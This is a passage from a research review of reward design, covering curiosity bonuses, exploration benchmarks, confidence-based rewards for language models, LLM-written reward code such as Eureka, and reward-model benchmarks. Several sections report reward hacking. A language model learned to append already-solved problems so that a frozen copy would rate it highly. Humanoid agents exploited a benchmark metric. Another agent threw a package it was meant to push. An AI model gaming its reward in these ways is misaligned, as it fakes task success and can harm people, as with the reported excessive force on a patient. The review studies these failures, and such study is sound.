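The discriminator in ordinary adversarial imitation can't serve this purpose. Once the agent has learned to imitate the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, and outputs one half for everything. Mu and colleagues instead train discriminators to tell successful attempts from failures, a difference that doesn't disappear as the agent improves. They also split the task into stages. For a cabinet door, the designer writes one test for whether the robot has grasped the handle and another for whether the door is open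 far enough. The reward in stage k is

r = k + ⅓ × tanh(D_k(s′))

where D_k is a network trained to distinguish attempts that got beyond stage k from those that did not. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, rewards in stage 1 stay below 1.34 and rewards in stage 2 above 1.66. Reaching a later stage therefore always raises the reward, and within a stage the network rewards progress towards the next one.

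New agents learned faster and did better with these rewards than with a reward for success alone. On some tasks they matched agents trained on rewards hand-written by experts. The expert reward for cabinet doors has more than 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms, so writing two short tests instead saves a lot of work. A person can also check the stages, but not the learned reward within each one.

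The order of the stages doesn't guarantee the right behaviour in every task. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer might define the stage as the number of needs the agent has met. The stage numbers alone would then give the reward [0, 1, 1, 2], which is twice [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] and keeps the agent at the water when the food is far away. An agent in Hungry Thirsty always becomes thirsty again, so it can't stay in the last stage the way a robot can by leaving a cabinet door open.

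### A learned intrinsic reward with new actions and a new algorithm

A fixed curiosity formula carries little knowledge from one agent to the next. A count bonus, for example, works with any set of actions and any algorithm, but each new agent starts with empty counts. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained an intrinsic reward that does carry knowledge over.

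A later method builds on the search for optimal rewards by Singh and colleagues, who tried thousands of reward functions one by one. A neural network with memory receives an agent's entire history so far, including the task rewards, and outputs an intrinsic reward at each step. The agent learns only from this intrinsic reward. A second calculation traces how the intrinsic rewards changed the agent's policy and adjusts the network so that future agents collect more task reward over their whole lives. After many agent lives, the researchers freeze the network's weights, but its memory still starts empty for every new agent.

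In one gridworld, the agent could collect three objects. Their values changed between lives but stayed within fixed ranges: between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. The learned reward encouraged new agents to try A and C in the first episodes and then return to whichever was better. It discouraged them from ever visiting B. A count bonus would have rewarded a first visit to B as much as a first visit to A.

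In another gridworld, with one hidden goal per life, the learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places only until they had found the goal. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward and a count bonus kept drawing agents away from the goal afterwards. When the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to discourage the current habit a few episodes before each swap, which helped agents adapt.

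Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents in the three-object world, either by swapping the effects of left and right and of up and down, or by adding four diagonal moves. New agents still learned well from the frozen reward, because it depended on where the agent went rather than which action took it there. The reward also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although the researchers had trained it with a different algorithm.

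Knowledge stored in a reward takes longer to help an agent than knowledge stored in a policy, but it remains useful after more kinds of changes to the agent. Two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward did poorly when the actions were reversed. When nothing changed, one of them did better than the learned reward because its agents could already navigate, while agents with a learned reward had to start with random movements.

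In these tests, the objects' values still came from the original ranges. If B became the most valuable object, the frozen reward would probably keep agents away from it, whereas a count bonus would at least send them there once. The learned reward is also harder to interpret than a curiosity formula. To interpret it, Zheng and colleagues had to feed it whole histories, such as one in which the agent had already visited A, and compare the resulting rewards for going to each object.

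## Experiments that train agents without a task reward

Zheng and colleagues needed a task reward to train the network that produced their intrinsic reward. A plain curiosity bonus doesn't require one, and the same formula can be used in any environment, but an agent trained on it may not learn to do anything the designer wants. To test this, researchers train agents on an intrinsic reward alone and use the task metric only to score them. In other experiments, they add a task reward, either from the start or after a period of free exploration, and measure how much the intrinsic reward helped.

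### Curiosity in 54 environments

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. Except in the mazes, the agents' only reward was for prediction error. The researchers hid the end of each game as well as the score, because one point for every step alive is enough to teach an agent to play Breakout well.

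In most of the Atari games, the score rose during training. Agents that predicted features learned as in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module outscored an agent that acted at random in 71 to 75 per cent of the games. Agents that predicted features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 67 to 70 per cent. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. Random play is easy to beat, however, and curious agents could still do worse than it in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

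In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An agent that learned from 128 copies explored much less of the game. A four-legged robot developed a movement like walking, and another agent learned to intercept and strike two balls.

### Why curiosity raises game scores

Burda and colleagues suggest that the scores rose because game designers lead players from familiar scenes to new ones and give points along the way. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out earns points and makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, so the ball becomes harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore avoids dying, even though its reward includes no penalty for it.

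On this account, much of the match between the curiosity reward and the game score comes from the environment. If a game moved the player to an unfamiliar place after every death, the same reward would encourage the agent to die.

In Pong, the curious agent's games against the built-in opponent became longer as training went on, but its score levelled off. It had learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win. When Burda and colleagues put curious agents in control of both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game software failed. It cycled through background colours and no longer responded to the agents' actions. Christiano and colleagues also saw endless rallies, but those came from gaps in a reward model's data, whereas the curiosity reward was never meant to represent winning.

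To predict whether a curious agent will score well, a person would have to know its reward formula, which events in the game are hard to predict, and whether those events earn points.

### New levels of Super Mario

Burda and colleagues also tested whether what an agent learns through curiosity helps it in a new environment. They trained agents on Level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros., moved them to another level, and continued training with curiosity as the only reward. For comparison, they trained other agents on the new level from scratch.

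Level 1-2 has different enemies and a different layout from Level 1-1 but the same daytime colours. Training on Level 1-1 first helped agents there with both learned and random features. Level 1-3 is set at night, and the benefit was smaller with learned features and absent with random ones. The curiosity formula was the same on every level, so the experiment measures how well the policy and the learned features transfer. Two pairs of levels from one game are limited evidence, and the researchers called for tests in a wider range of environments.

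### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen the noisy-TV problem in their games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. It never found the goal with this reward alone, but it typically learned to reach the goal every time once they added a curiosity reward.

The next experiment added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent could now earn curiosity reward at any time by changing the channel, and learning slowed drastically. In some long runs, it still learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal reward probably helped, because it gave the agent a reason to leave the television, which the curiosity reward alone would not have done.

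### Exploring Montezuma's Revenge

In the experiments that introduced random network distillation, Burda and colleagues first trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge without the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700, compared with an average of 4,753 for human players. But the agents did not keep scoring at that level, because picking up a key or opening a door no longer earned them a reward once it had become familiar.

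The researchers then combined the bonus with the score in six games known to be hard to explore. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | Score only | Score and forward-model error | Score and random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
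| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three of the games and little or none in the others. The agents that scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge with forward-model error were the ones that got stuck between two rooms. The best agents in that game often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. The level has four keys, each of which opens only one door, and a player has to save two of them for the doors at the end, passing up the immediate rewards for using them on easier doors. The bonus gave the agents too little incentive to save keys, so they succeeded only by accident.

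After collecting all the points they could reliably get, the agents often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus.

#### The same bonuses with one learner

Researchers often test a new exploration bonus with a new learning algorithm, longer training or different settings, any of which could explain a higher score. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by giving every agent the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of play, about a tenth as many as in most of the random network distillation experiments. All agents received the game's score plus a bonus, and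 the researchers tuned each bonus only on Montezuma's Revenge.

An older bonus based on pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points in that game, as good as the newer methods. In five of six hard games, agents with any of the bonuses did no better than an agent that occasionally took a random action. In easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while curiosity and random network distillation only matched the agent that took occasional random actions.

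Ali Taïga and colleagues did not test the complete random network distillation method, because they left out several techniques from the original experiments, such as separate value estimates for the game reward and the bonus. Their results still suggest that success in Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of how well a bonus will work in other games, and that better learning algorithms may explain some of the progress that researchers had credited to better rewards.

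### Pretraining for tasks chosen later

Exploration without a task reward would be most useful if it prepared an agent for tasks that nobody had chosen yet. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which measures how well it does so. An agent first spends up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then gets 100,000 steps with the reward for a particular task. The 12 tasks include making a two-legged walker flip, making a four-legged robot jump, and moving a robot arm to a given corner.

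A score of 100 per cent means that the agent does as well after its 100,000 steps as an agent trained on the task reward for two million. Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards, with the same learning algorithm for all of them:

| What the agent earns reward for | Methods | Transfer to new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error or uncertainty | Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation, Disagreement | Better; the curiosity module led when agents saw images |
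| Visiting widely spread states | APT, ProtoRL | Better; both led when agents received exact coordinates |
| Learning distinct skills | Diversity is All You Need, SMM, APS | Worse; not the best on average on any task |

The best methods reached only 40 to 70 per cent. When agents received exact coordinates, such as joint positions, a new agent with no pretraining did about as well in 100,000 steps as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining was more useful when agents had to learn from images, perhaps because it taught them which parts of an image matter. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining made no difference or made the agent worse at learning the task. Laskin and colleagues considered this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods, since the main attraction of training without a task reward is that it can continue indefinitely.

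In this benchmark, the intrinsic reward stops when the task begins, and only the trained networks carry over. The low scores may therefore be partly due to how the agents used those networks. Laskin and colleagues suspected that agents with a set of skills, in particular, needed a better way to adapt those skills to a task.

#### Four intrinsic rewards in one gridworld framework

In a later comparison, *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) also found little benefit from learning skills. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds with rooms, keys and doors. They trained agents for 40 million frames on the task reward plus a count bonus, a curiosity reward or a reward for acting randomly. A reward for distinct skills can conflict with the task, so they trained the agent on that reward alone for 25 million frames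 and then on the task for 15 million.

When agents received a simple code for each square in view, the count bonus led to the fastest learning in every environment, including a large key-and-door puzzle on which most of the other agents struggled. When agents received images of the same environments instead, the count bonus failed in most of them. The researchers had to compress each image into a short code before counting it, and the codes missed important details. The change affected the reward for random actions less because that reward doesn't depend on recognising states.

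Agents pretrained on skills earned less than agents trained on the task reward alone, both with codes and with images. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the pretrained agents had only 15 million frames with the task reward and the others had 40 million. But the way they explored also seems to have contributed. With simple codes, they covered more squares than any other agents in three of the four kinds of environment, yet earned less. Kayal and colleagues found that they often spent their time in corners and other places where it was easy to tell which skill was active. Visiting almost every square does not help an agent much if it has rarely picked up the key and then gone to the door.

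### Intrinsic objectives and human play

A task score may be the wrong standard for an agent that explores freely, since people also do things in games that earn no points. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) instead compared agents with human players. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and game. Some agents had learned from the score, some from curiosity or random network distillation, and some from the score combined with one of these. They also included an agent that acted at random and one that did nothing.

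To measure similarity to human play, they shrank each screen image to 8 × 8 pixels with four shades of grey. They counted the images that both the agent and the human players had seen, and divided by the number that either had seen. They checked which other measures correlated with this similarity across the 26 combinations.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
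|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (how widely and evenly the agent's images were spread) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain (how much the agent's experience revealed about the game's rules) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment (how much the agent's actions affected what it saw next) | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human players than task reward did, while empowerment correlated about as strongly as task reward. Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic objectives may be better for building agents that behave like human players.

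The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The researchers calculated all the measures from recordings, so they did not show that an agent trained to maximise input entropy would play like a person. The similarity measure also ignores the order in which an agent saw the images and the actions it took. The agents that did nothing push up all the correlations, because they scored at or near the bottom on almost every measure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the published values give a correlation of 0.83 between input entropy and human similarity, but this drops to about 0.05 without the agent that did nothing. The correlation between task reward and human similarity rises from 0.69 to 0.96, mostly because one agent was far ahead on both measures. The correlation for input entropy stays at about 0.8 in Breakout and 0.6 in Seaquest.

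Du (2023), in *Human-Centric Reward Design*, applied the same three intrinsic objectives to children, adults and artificial agents exploring Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which players gather materials and make tools. Higher values of the objectives consistently went with more achievements in the game for children and adults, but not for the artificial agents. Children who talked more about their goals tended to have higher empowerment, though this explained only 28 per cent of the variation, and Du found no significant relationship in adults. People may score highly on these objectives because they are pursuing their own goals, in which case rewarding an agent for the objectives would not be enough to give it the same goals.

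### Exploration guided by human knowledge

An agent rewarded for novelty in Crafter lacks the knowledge a person would bring, such as that trees provide wood, so it may spend as much time on useless new events as on useful ones. Du's method, ELLM, uses the language model GPT-3 to supply this knowledge. GPT-3 receives a description of the agent's situation and generates sensible goals. Another program captions what the agent has just done, and the agent earns a reward if the caption is close in meaning to one of these goals. A filter stops it from repeatedly earning the reward for the same goal.

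The goals are in plain English, so anyone can read them. But the reward also depends on how a second language model measures similarity. When an agent chopped a tree, it was also likely to earn the reward for chopping grass, because the two phrases are so alike. Performance dropped when Du replaced perfect captions with ones from a trained model, but it remained fairly good.

Klissarov and colleagues introduced Motif in 2023. According to Yu and colleagues, it compares pairs of observations by their descriptions of events and derives an intrinsic reward from the resulting preferences. Yu and colleagues class both methods as intrinsic in mechanism, with AI as the source.

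Motif and ELLM are both mixed cases in the three-way division by source. Motif's reward comes from judgements about pairs, like a reward model trained on human feedback, but its purpose is to encourage exploration in general. ELLM is closer to curiosity because its reward changes with the agent's situation and with what it has already done. Both can direct an agent towards things people would consider worthwhile, but would probably work less well in a world that doesn't behave as people expect. Du's analysis of GPT-3's suggestions, for instance, has a separate category for goals that the rules of Crafter don't allow.

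### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Developers often use a hand-coded reward to train language models on mathematics problems, giving 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. This requires known solutions, or test cases if the task is to write a program. Since 2025, several groups have tried to train models without solutions or test cases by rewarding a model for its own confidence or for agreement among its answers to the same problem.

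In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained language models using a measure called self-certainty as the reward. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole answer. If there were only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each would give a self-certainty of 0. A probability of 0.7 for one token and 0.1 for each of the others would give 0.43, while 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others would give 2.08. The reward is the same whether or not the favoured token is right.

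Zhao and colleagues trained a model with three billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems, using the model's own confidence as the reward. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and training made the answers it was more confident in more likely. They compared this reward with two others. One used the known solutions, and the other rewarded answers that matched the model's most common answer to the problem.

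| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting program output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known solutions | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, the confidence reward did nearly as well as rewards based on known solutions. It also improved the model's programming more than they did, although the training data contained no programming problems. Zhao and colleagues think this is because confidence depends on every step of an answer, so rewarding it encourages clear reasoning in general, while the other rewards depend only on the result. Some of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, at first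 answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense and got 0.2 per cent of the school problems right. After training on confidence, it got 71 per cent right.

#### What happens when the reward is frozen

In most of these experiments, the model being trained also measured confidence, so the reward changed throughout training. Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to raise its reward by adding another, already solved problem after its answer, because the frozen copy assigned high confidence to that text. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained measured its own confidence.

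The reward would therefore fail the relearning test, as some of McKinney and colleagues' reward models did.

#### Collapse under longer training

Two of the same researchers later took part in a more critical study, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, using four measures of confidence, including self-certainty, as rewards. The confidence came from the model being trained, so there was no frozen copy to exploit.

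The four confidence rewards worked at first. The best raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved to 16.6 per cent after 30 updates, while the share reached 15.4 per cent after 100 updates with a reward based on test cases. All four confidence rewards later stopped helping or made the model worse. With self-certainty as the reward, the share fell to 9.3 per cent by update 200.

The main symptom was that answers became too short. They averaged about 7,300 tokens early in training and between 731 and 1,049 after 100 updates, compared with about 5,300 for the reward based on test cases. A model can be more certain of a short answer, even when the problem requires long reasoning. Shorter answers may also explain part of the early gain, because the model could write at most 8,192 tokens and may often have reached that limit before finishing.

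Transfer to mathematics also got worse. Jin and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every problem in a set of competition problems. Between updates 80 and 105, the share that one of the confidence-trained models solved at least once fell from 76.7 to 60 per cent. Over the same period, the model trained with test cases improved slightly when scored on its most common answer to each problem.

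These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose three-billion-weight model wrote longer answers as training went on and got better at programming. The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Zhao and colleagues started from models with little training in following instructions, while Jin and colleagues started from one that already wrote long chains of reasoning, so it had more skill to lose when pushed towards confidence. Zhao and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which Jin and colleagues did not. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems in only one experiment, and stopped after 50 updates.

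Rewards for agreement can fail in a similar way. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models exploited such rewards when the most common answer was wrong. Once a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it receives the full reward, so the reward no longer favors a different answer.

A confidence reward reduces entropy, whereas exploration methods such as curiosity mostly increase it, as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) points out. A count bonus shrinks as states become familiar, but a confidence reward grows as the model becomes more certain, so it keeps strengthening whatever the model already does, including its mistakes.

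Jin and colleagues could delay the collapse, but not prevent it, by changing how many answers the model wrote per problem and how randomly it chose its words. They also found that starting with the confidence reward and later switching to test cases worked no better than using test cases from the start. They recommend building checks for correct answers where possible and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training.

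## Benchmarks of language-model-written rewards and of reward models

A benchmark puts many reward functions through the same test, so it can compare them more fairly than separate experiments can. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark does this for intrinsic rewards. For the other two sources, researchers mostly use two kinds of test. To test reward code written by a language model, they train agents on it and score the agents. To test a reward model, they give it ready-made answers and count how often it prefers the right one, which involves no training.

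### Searching for reward code with Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that designers go through when they write a reward by hand. Their system gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward function. It then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each function that runs.
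3. The task metric scores the agents, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. GPT-4 receives that function, with a record of how the metric and each component of the reward changed during training, and writes improved versions.

The record in step 4 helps GPT-4 find the part that needs changing. A component that stays near zero throughout training, for example, may need a larger scale or a different formula. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the metric, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

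Eureka's reward functions did as well as or better than those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83 per cent), with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The training settings favoured the human-written rewards, because the tasks' developers had tuned the settings for them. But Eureka could try 400 reward functions on each task, in five searches of five rounds each, with 16 functions per round.

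Most of Eureka's reward functions that outperformed human-written ones correlated only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively. Eureka also improved on human rewards when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward, which fits the mistakes that experts made in Hungry Thirsty.

Eureka needs a metric to choose the best agent. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) instead used the judgements of people who watched pairs of clips of the trained agents and picked the better one. The system turned these choices into chess-style ratings, and GPT-4 then changed or combined the highly rated reward functions. Although people's judgements determined which reward functions were kept, the final one was still a readable program. In a driving simulator, comparisons by a new group of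 judges gave a human driver a rating of 1586, REvolve's best agent 1575, and an agent trained on an expert's reward 1397. The gap between the two agents' ratings implies that people would prefer REvolve's driving about 74 per cent of the time.

Hazra and colleagues also used the finished rewards to train new agents in two unfamiliar environments. In a new landscape with traffic lanes, cars trained on REvolve's reward lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 710 for cars trained on the expert's reward. In heavier traffic, the REvolve cars lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the expert's. The researchers suspect that the cars' vision system sometimes missed oncoming traffic. If so, REvolve's reward may have generalised better than it appears from these figures.

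### Fourteen methods in one framework

Many variants of this loop followed, but their developers tested them with different language models, tasks and training algorithms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, puts 14 methods into one framework, BIRD. BIRD represents each method as a list of settings, and methods that share a step use the same code for it.

The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 agents, except with CARD, which trained four. REvolve, using an automatic score instead of human judges, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. On the fourth, it came behind RDA, in which a model that can interpret images watches the agents and rates them. No other method consistently beat the rest. Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller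 gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most from its own reward function during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- choosing rewards by whether agents succeeded at the task
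- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. They included feedback on each component of the reward, which had made a large difference in Ma and colleagues' experiment. It may have mattered less here because Claude Opus 5 needs less guidance than GPT-4 did. Some of the four successes may be due to chance, since testing 30 useless choices at the 95 per cent confidence level would produce about one apparent success.

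The researchers improved RDA through a series of simple changes, made one at a time, trying 24 versions on four tasks. The final version came second among eight methods overall, and a variant that used the environments' own scores to choose rewards came first. Both kept these ranks when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

### High scores for strange behaviour

To check the benchmark scores behind these rankings, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully each agent had completed its task and, for most tasks, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

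| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm moves objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo: simple simulated bodies move or balance | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: a robot arm cares for a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

In Assistax, human raters were more generous than the benchmark, probably because they could not see whether the tool was touching the patient properly. In HumanoidBench, they were much stricter. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reward needed for success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the humanoids flailed wildly as they moved.

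The benchmark score here was itself a hand-coded reward, supplied with HumanoidBench, that combined posture, forward speed and low effort. The researchers wrote two policies by hand to show that it was easy to exploit. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the best trained agents. A more effective search for reward code can therefore make behaviour worse if the metric that guides it can be exploited in this way.

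Some strange behaviour would also be dangerous. One agent trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper. On clips that both rated, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. However, they gave the humanoids the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings.

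On high-scoring agents, completion ratings from a model that watches videos differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people, so replacing human raters with the model would not solve the problem. The model's ratings are least reliable when a search that relies on them has to choose between good agents.

### What readable code did and did not protect against

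All these reward functions were short programs that a person could read, which made some faults easy to detect and repair but didn't prevent them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RDA, describes a humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package there. A reward for getting a package to its target can favour throwing even if no line of code mentions it, so a reader has to imagine the possibility or watch the agent.

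RDA splits the task into smaller steps, and a model rates each step from video. In one case, it detected that the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso instead of using both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's contact is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0.1, the agent receives a tenth of the original reward for forward movement. RDA could make this precise repair because the reward had separate, named terms.

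On four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents scored 0.70 for instruction following, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for agents trained on human-written rewards. RDA's success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. Another model assigned the instruction-following scores, so they may share the weaknesses that the human check in BIRD revealed.

Reward code also fails when it lacks information it needs. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, asked GPT-4o for a reward that would make a rescue agent deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. The reward function received only the current state and action, which did not show what the agent had delivered last. Some of the programs used variables that did not exist, and an automatic check rejected them. Others used the agent's current location as a proxy for its last delivery, and these ran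 normally but rewarded the wrong behaviour.

A reader could find such a guess in the code, but it would be hard to find in a neural network. To repair it, Qian and colleagues needed a different kind of reward function, one with access to the previous subtask, as a reward machine would have. People rated how well the agents followed the delivery rule at 4.76 out of 5 with this reward, compared with 2.42 with the ordinary kind.

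### How benchmarks test reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Each item has a question, a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model passes if it gives the good answer a higher score. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 questions come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time instead of 50.

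The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a chatbot to say "red" every time.

The table shows results for three models from 2025.

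| Domain | What the model has to recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sparse-autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 68.7 |
| Precise instructions | The answer that obeys a rule, such as not using the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 | 42.8 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 | 64.5 |
| Safety | The appropriate refusal or reply | 96.7 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
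| Focus | The answer that addresses the question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.6 |
| Ties | All the right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 79.4 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 73.8 |

The eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model that Malik and colleagues asked to judge the answers. The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' model, which has readable features behind each score. It scored slightly higher than an older Skywork model built on a Llama model of the same family (73.1), so readable features did not necessarily reduce accuracy. But it scored about ten points lower than Skywork-Reward-V2.

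### Accuracy on unfamiliar material

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. Some of this drop comes from the format, which changed from choosing between two answers to choosing among four. Even if the questions were no harder, a model that judges 90 per cent of pairs correctly would pick the right answer out of four only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), assuming its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for the new models they trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

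Accuracy also depends on who decides which answer is right. In early 2026, *R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, tested language models on pairs of answers from three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro judged 92 per cent of the pairs correctly in RewardBench 2, but only 78 per cent in HelpSteer3 and 63 per cent in PPE-Preference, which both use human preferences. These lower scores are not all due to mistakes by the model, because people often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier choices.

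RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for typing errors, web-browsing agents or languages other than English, so a high average score on it is weak evidence that a reward model would be accurate in, say, Swahili. Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, list specialised benchmarks for all three areas.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's success much better in best-of-N sampling than in the other main use of reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on this task, with 16 answers to each question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked.

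They also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. Very low benchmark scores were associated with worse policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, and these had either started from a different language model than the one being trained or learned from different kinds of questions.

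In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only scores answers written by the original language model, whereas training moves the language model towards answers that the benchmark may not cover. The benchmark score is also a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work with a new learner. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a successful reward model to their own language model instead of reusing the finished reward model.

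Other benchmarks show a similar gap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users. Its rank correlation with results in practice was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks.

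A benchmark for a particular field may predict best-of-N results in that field better than a general benchmark does, but the evidence is weak. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations. Its ranking correlated at 0.70 with best-of-N results in counselling, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Judging by the reported p-values, only about nine reward models were compared, too few to establish that the specialised benchmark is better. The best-of-N results also measured how closely the chosen replies resembled a counsellor's wording, not whether they would help anyone.

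### Overoptimisation
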